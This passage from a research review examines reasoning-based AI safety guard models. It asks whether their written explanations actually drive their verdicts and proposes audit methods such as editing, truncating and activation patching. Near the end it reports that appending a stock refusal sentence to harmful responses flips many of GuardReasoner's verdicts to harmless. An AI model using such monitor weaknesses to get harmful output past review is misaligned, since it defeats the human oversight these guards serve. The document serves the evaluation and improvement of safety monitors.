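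| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Verdict, then explanation (ThinkGuard) | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |

ThinkGuard gives its verdict before it writes its critique, so the critique cannot have influenced the verdict. Training on critiques may still have made the verdicts slightly better, perhaps because a model learns more about a case when it has to predict an explanation. So even if a guard improves after training on explanations, it may not be using them when it decides.

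### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines reasoning with a policy that the operator supplies. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (November 2026) still lists the original two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. Researchers can use the model for tasks its developers did not plan for. *OwlSight* (2026), for example, uses the definition of a risk factor, with criteria for when it applies, as the policy in the system prompt.

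*SafePro* (2026) reports detection accuracy of 50.5% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 10.9% for Qwen3Guard on requests for professional work that an AI agent should not carry out. The paper attributes the gap to gpt-oss-safeguard's adaptable policy and explicit reasoning. But gpt-oss-safeguard received a policy written to match the benchmark's criteria, while Qwen3Guard used its fixed list of harms, so the policy alone could explain the difference. Running gpt-oss-safeguard with the same policy and as little reasoning as possible would help separate the effect of the policy from that of the reasoning.

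Long policies are harder for the monitor. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that both sizes were much better at judging one rule at a time than at finding every violated rule in a full policy. Some of that gain may come from the benchmark, where the wording of a rule alone is often enough to predict the label.

AdaGuard, a guard for agents from Feng and colleagues, decides for each rule whether to reason. Its training includes a reward based on the difference reasoning makes to the verdict, which discourages reasoning on easy examples. The paper reports that reasoning improves the verdicts on balance.

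### Checking a verdict against its reasons

The main claim for all these guards is that people can check them. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking three annotators to relabel cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark's label. The annotators could see the guard's prediction and explanation. They agreed 93.8% of the time, though the paper doesn't specify whether this was with each other or with the guard. With the corrected labels, the average F1 of the largest GuardReasoner model rose from 84.09 to 90.98.

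That score could hardly have fallen, because the annotators reviewed only cases that counted as errors, so every label they changed turned an error into a success. They had also just read an explanation arguing for the guard's answer. Showing a second group the same cases without the explanations would have measured how much the explanations influenced the labels. Liu and colleagues themselves call agreement of this kind a "crude proxy" for explainability.

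Sometimes the text and the verdict plainly disagree. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe guards that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and guards that describe a harmless request and then answer "unsafe". An operator can catch these errors by reading. To measure them, the researchers had evaluators score how well the reasoning applies the policy (S_pg) and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning (S_de), and combined the two:

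S_pec = λ · S_pg + (1 − λ) · S_de

The training method keeps only examples that score well, then aligns the guard's activations with those from consistent examples. It improved both consistency and accuracy, but higher consistency did not always come with higher accuracy. On prompts, a small version of the guard trained without the filtering step scored 8.53 for consistency and 74.1 for F1. The same model trained without the alignment step was less consistent, at 8.20, but much more accurate, with an F1 of 80.6.

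A high consistency score also doesn't show whether the written reasoning led to the verdict. If the first alarming word fixed a guard's verdict as "unsafe" and the guard then generated an argument to match, it would still get a perfect score. LPG usually cited the right rule without applying it, which shows how convincing such an output can look.

### Editing the reasons

An auditor can test whether a guard's verdict depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose a guard flags "How do I kill a Python process?" and writes that the user wants to kill a snake. The auditor keeps the prompt, changes that sentence to say that the user wants to stop a program, and lets the guard finish. If the verdict depends on the written reason, it should change to "safe". The auditor also needs a control edit that changes the wording but not the meaning, since any unfamiliar text can affect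 a model's verdict.

The auditor can also truncate the reasoning after each sentence and ask for the verdict immediately. If the guard gives the same verdict with no reasoning at all, the written reasoning did not affect the verdict in that case.

Neither test shows why the guard wrote about a snake. The word "kill" may have led it to write that sentence, and the verdict may then have followed from the sentence. In that case, the text would accurately describe the last step but omit the shortcut before it. To check both steps, the auditor can use the stated reason to predict verdicts on altered prompts. If the snake was the problem, "How do I kill an Excel process?" should pass. If the guard flags that too, its stated reason was wrong, even if the verdict followed from it.

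Researchers have run tests like these mostly on general-purpose models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that truncated the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the link between reasoning and answer varied widely across tasks. *BEAVER* (2025) held each chain of reasoning fixed and calculated bounds on how likely an unsafe answer was to follow. In a toxicity test on two models, the method certified the answer as risky for only 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains in which the model had decided to refuse. In a programming test, it did so for 22% and 49% of the chains in which the model had drafted secure code.

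This method should be easier to apply to a guard, because its answer is only a word or two and the auditor can read off the probability of each verdict after any given reasoning. Few developers seem to have tried it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* notes that existing reasoning guards generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful.

### A small classifier that keeps pace

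If reasoning improves verdicts, removing it should make them worse. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter text classifier that reads the whole input in one pass and writes nothing. The table gives F1 averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The score for the largest GuardReasoner comes from Liu and colleagues.

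| Guard | Parameters | Writes reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | yes | 81.35 |
| Llama, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | no | 81.42 |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | no | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24 billion | yes | 82.05 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3 billion | yes | 82.50 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 8 billion | yes | 84.09 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because only the reasoning differs. The 0.07-point gap between them is well within the variation between training runs. LeanGuard uses about a hundredth of the computation of GuardReasoner-1B and scores slightly higher, though its underlying model is newer. Na's comparison stops at three billion parameters, and the largest GuardReasoner beats LeanGuard by 1.2 points. That lead could come from its size, its reasoning or both.

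Liu and colleagues had reported a large benefit from reasoning. Their smallest model scored 81.0 after the first stage of reasoning training, compared with 74.7 after training on the same mix of datasets with labels only. Na's label-only result of 81.42 suggests that Liu's control was unusually weak. The label-only control for Liu's largest model also appears weak. It scored 56.6 at detecting refusals, while a version trained on WildGuard's data alone had scored 87.7. At detecting harmful responses, the control was only 0.3 points behind the reasoning model.

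Na interprets the result to mean that either nobody has established that a guard needs to reason, or current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. There is good evidence that the benchmarks are easy. A single direction in LeanGuard's activations separates harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.926, and LeanGuard reaches an F1 of 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply, which these benchmarks don't include.

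The two readings can both be true, and neither shows that LeanGuard responds to harm. LeanGuard was trained on the same corpus as GuardReasoner and could match GuardReasoner on these benchmarks by learning the same shortcuts. Feng and colleagues' refusal test would be quick to run on LeanGuard.

### Writing the reasons again

Na also concludes that GuardReasoner mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached. When the guard wrote its reasoning again for the same inputs, the final verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a companion study of a guard that also reads images, found changes in 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Longer reasoning was no more likely to end in a correct verdict.

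These figures are weaker evidence than they look. We would expect stable verdicts from a guard that ignores its reasoning, but also from one that reasons reliably. Someone who does the same long division five times should get the same answer each time, even though the answer depends on the working. The experiment compares one run of reasoning with another, but the relevant comparison is between the guard's verdicts with and without reasoning.

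Reasoning can correct many of a guard model's mistakes even if it rarely changes the verdict. If the initial verdict is wrong on 15% of inputs, changing it on 5% of inputs could correct a third of the errors.

Na offers a second piece of evidence from a probe fitted to the guard's activations at the moment of the verdict. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at an early token of the reasoning and about the same at the end. This suggests that much of the information about the verdict is present early, but, as with any diagnostic probe, it doesn't show that the guard ignores what it writes afterwards. Forcing GuardReasoner to answer immediately, and then after each sentence, would directly test whether the later reasoning affects the verdict.

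In one result that points the other way, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner only 10.1% when thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Na attributes the difference to GuardReasoner's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to set a threshold. In the image study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at one extreme or the other. This clustering is a problem for an operator who needs a strict threshold, but it is what one would expect if the verdict simply repeats a conclusion that the written reasoning has just stated.

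### Reasoning in hidden states

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, which is designed to keep the benefits of reasoning without the computation needed to write it out. LR-GUARD was trained to imitate Arbiter, a guard that writes out the best case for a harmless reading of a prompt, then the best case for a harmful one, and then a comparison. LR-GUARD replaces these texts with 32 special tokens that it adds to the prompt, eight for each reading and sixteen for the comparison. It processes them all in one pass and then writes its verdict.

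Training pulls the activations at these tokens towards the teacher's. If h_i summarises the teacher's activations for stage i and z_i summarises LR-GUARD's, the penalty is

Σ_i [ 1 − cos(h_i, z_i) ]

Other parts of the training reward correct verdicts and the ability to recover the teacher's text. On one GPU, LR-GUARD takes about 0.5 seconds per prompt, while Arbiter takes 9.8. LR-GUARD's F1 was higher than Arbiter's in six of nine comparisons.

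If an operator asks for reasons, LR-GUARD uses a separate set of trained weights to write them from the stored activations, which brings its total time to 2.8 seconds. This text comes after the verdict, so editing it can't change the verdict, as with ThinkGuard's critique. An auditor needs to know whether the text accurately describes the hidden computation.

Islam and colleagues' main evidence is that the reconstructed texts are similar to the teacher's, scoring 0.83 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But the teacher is a different model, so its reasoning doesn't record what LR-GUARD did. When the two disagree on a prompt, a perfect copy of the teacher's reasoning would support the teacher's verdict rather than LR-GUARD's. Two texts can also score as very similar even if they differ in a crucial word, such as "safe" in one and "unsafe" in the other.

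The reconstructed text may also not reflect the hidden reasoning. The weights that write it have access to the stored activations for the whole prompt as well as for the special tokens, so they could produce teacher-like reasoning from the prompt alone. To test this, an auditor could replace the special tokens' activations with those from another prompt before reconstruction. If the text stayed the same, it would not describe the special tokens' activations.

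In a human evaluation of 100 prompts, a single annotator judged that the reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. At the observed rate, an operator who asked for reasons would get an explanation that doesn't match the verdict in roughly one case in seven.

The interventions on the hidden states are better evidence, but for a narrower claim. The researchers replaced the activations at all 32 tokens with those from another prompt that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. Confidence in the correct verdict rose on average when the other prompt had the same label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label. This shows that the verdict depends on what these tokens contain, which similarity scores cannot establish.

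The result doesn't show that the tokens contain reasoning. If activations from an unrelated harmful prompt work as well as the prompt's own, the activations may carry little more than a general signal for "harmful". The rise in confidence may also reflect the choice of donor prompts. LR-GUARD had classified all of them correctly, but it had misclassified some of the prompts that received their activations. A better test of whether the stages do what their names suggest would be to replace only the eight tokens for the harmless reading and check whether the verdict and the reconstructed text change together.

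### Where written reasoning helps

Reasoning seems to help most when a guard has to combine a rule with the facts of a case. The judge on the crossed benchmark of bank accounts did little better than chance until it could work step by step. Qwen3-4B also did better with reasoning in the removal test by Li and colleagues. Both results fit Na's prediction about policies that take several steps. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, and PolicyShiftGuard did worse with it.

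Written reasoning offers much less protection against a shortcut in the training data. Adding a stock refusal sentence changed 16–22% of GuardReasoner's verdicts on harmful responses, even though GuardReasoner writes its reasons before its verdict. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues produced its training reasoning by having GPT-4o justify labels it could already see. Nearly every refusal was labeled "unharmful", and the obvious justification is that the assistant refused, so GuardReasoner may have learned to argue that a response is unharmful because it contains a refusal. Reasoning doesn't cause the effect by itself, however, because the Nemotron reasoning guard showed almost none of it.

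The reasoning in the flipped cases would be worth reading to see whether it reveals the shortcut. If GuardReasoner wrote that the response was harmless because it refused, an operator could spot the mistake. But if it wrote that the response contained no harmful details, an operator could not tell from the text that the monitor had relied on the refusal.

Na proposes using a fast guard for most cases and sending uncertain ones to a slower reasoner or a person. When the fast guard for images and text handed off the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. But a guard can have high confidence in a verdict that rests on a shortcut. An operator who routes cases by confidence should add refusal sentences to harmful responses and count how many the fast guard clears without handing them off.
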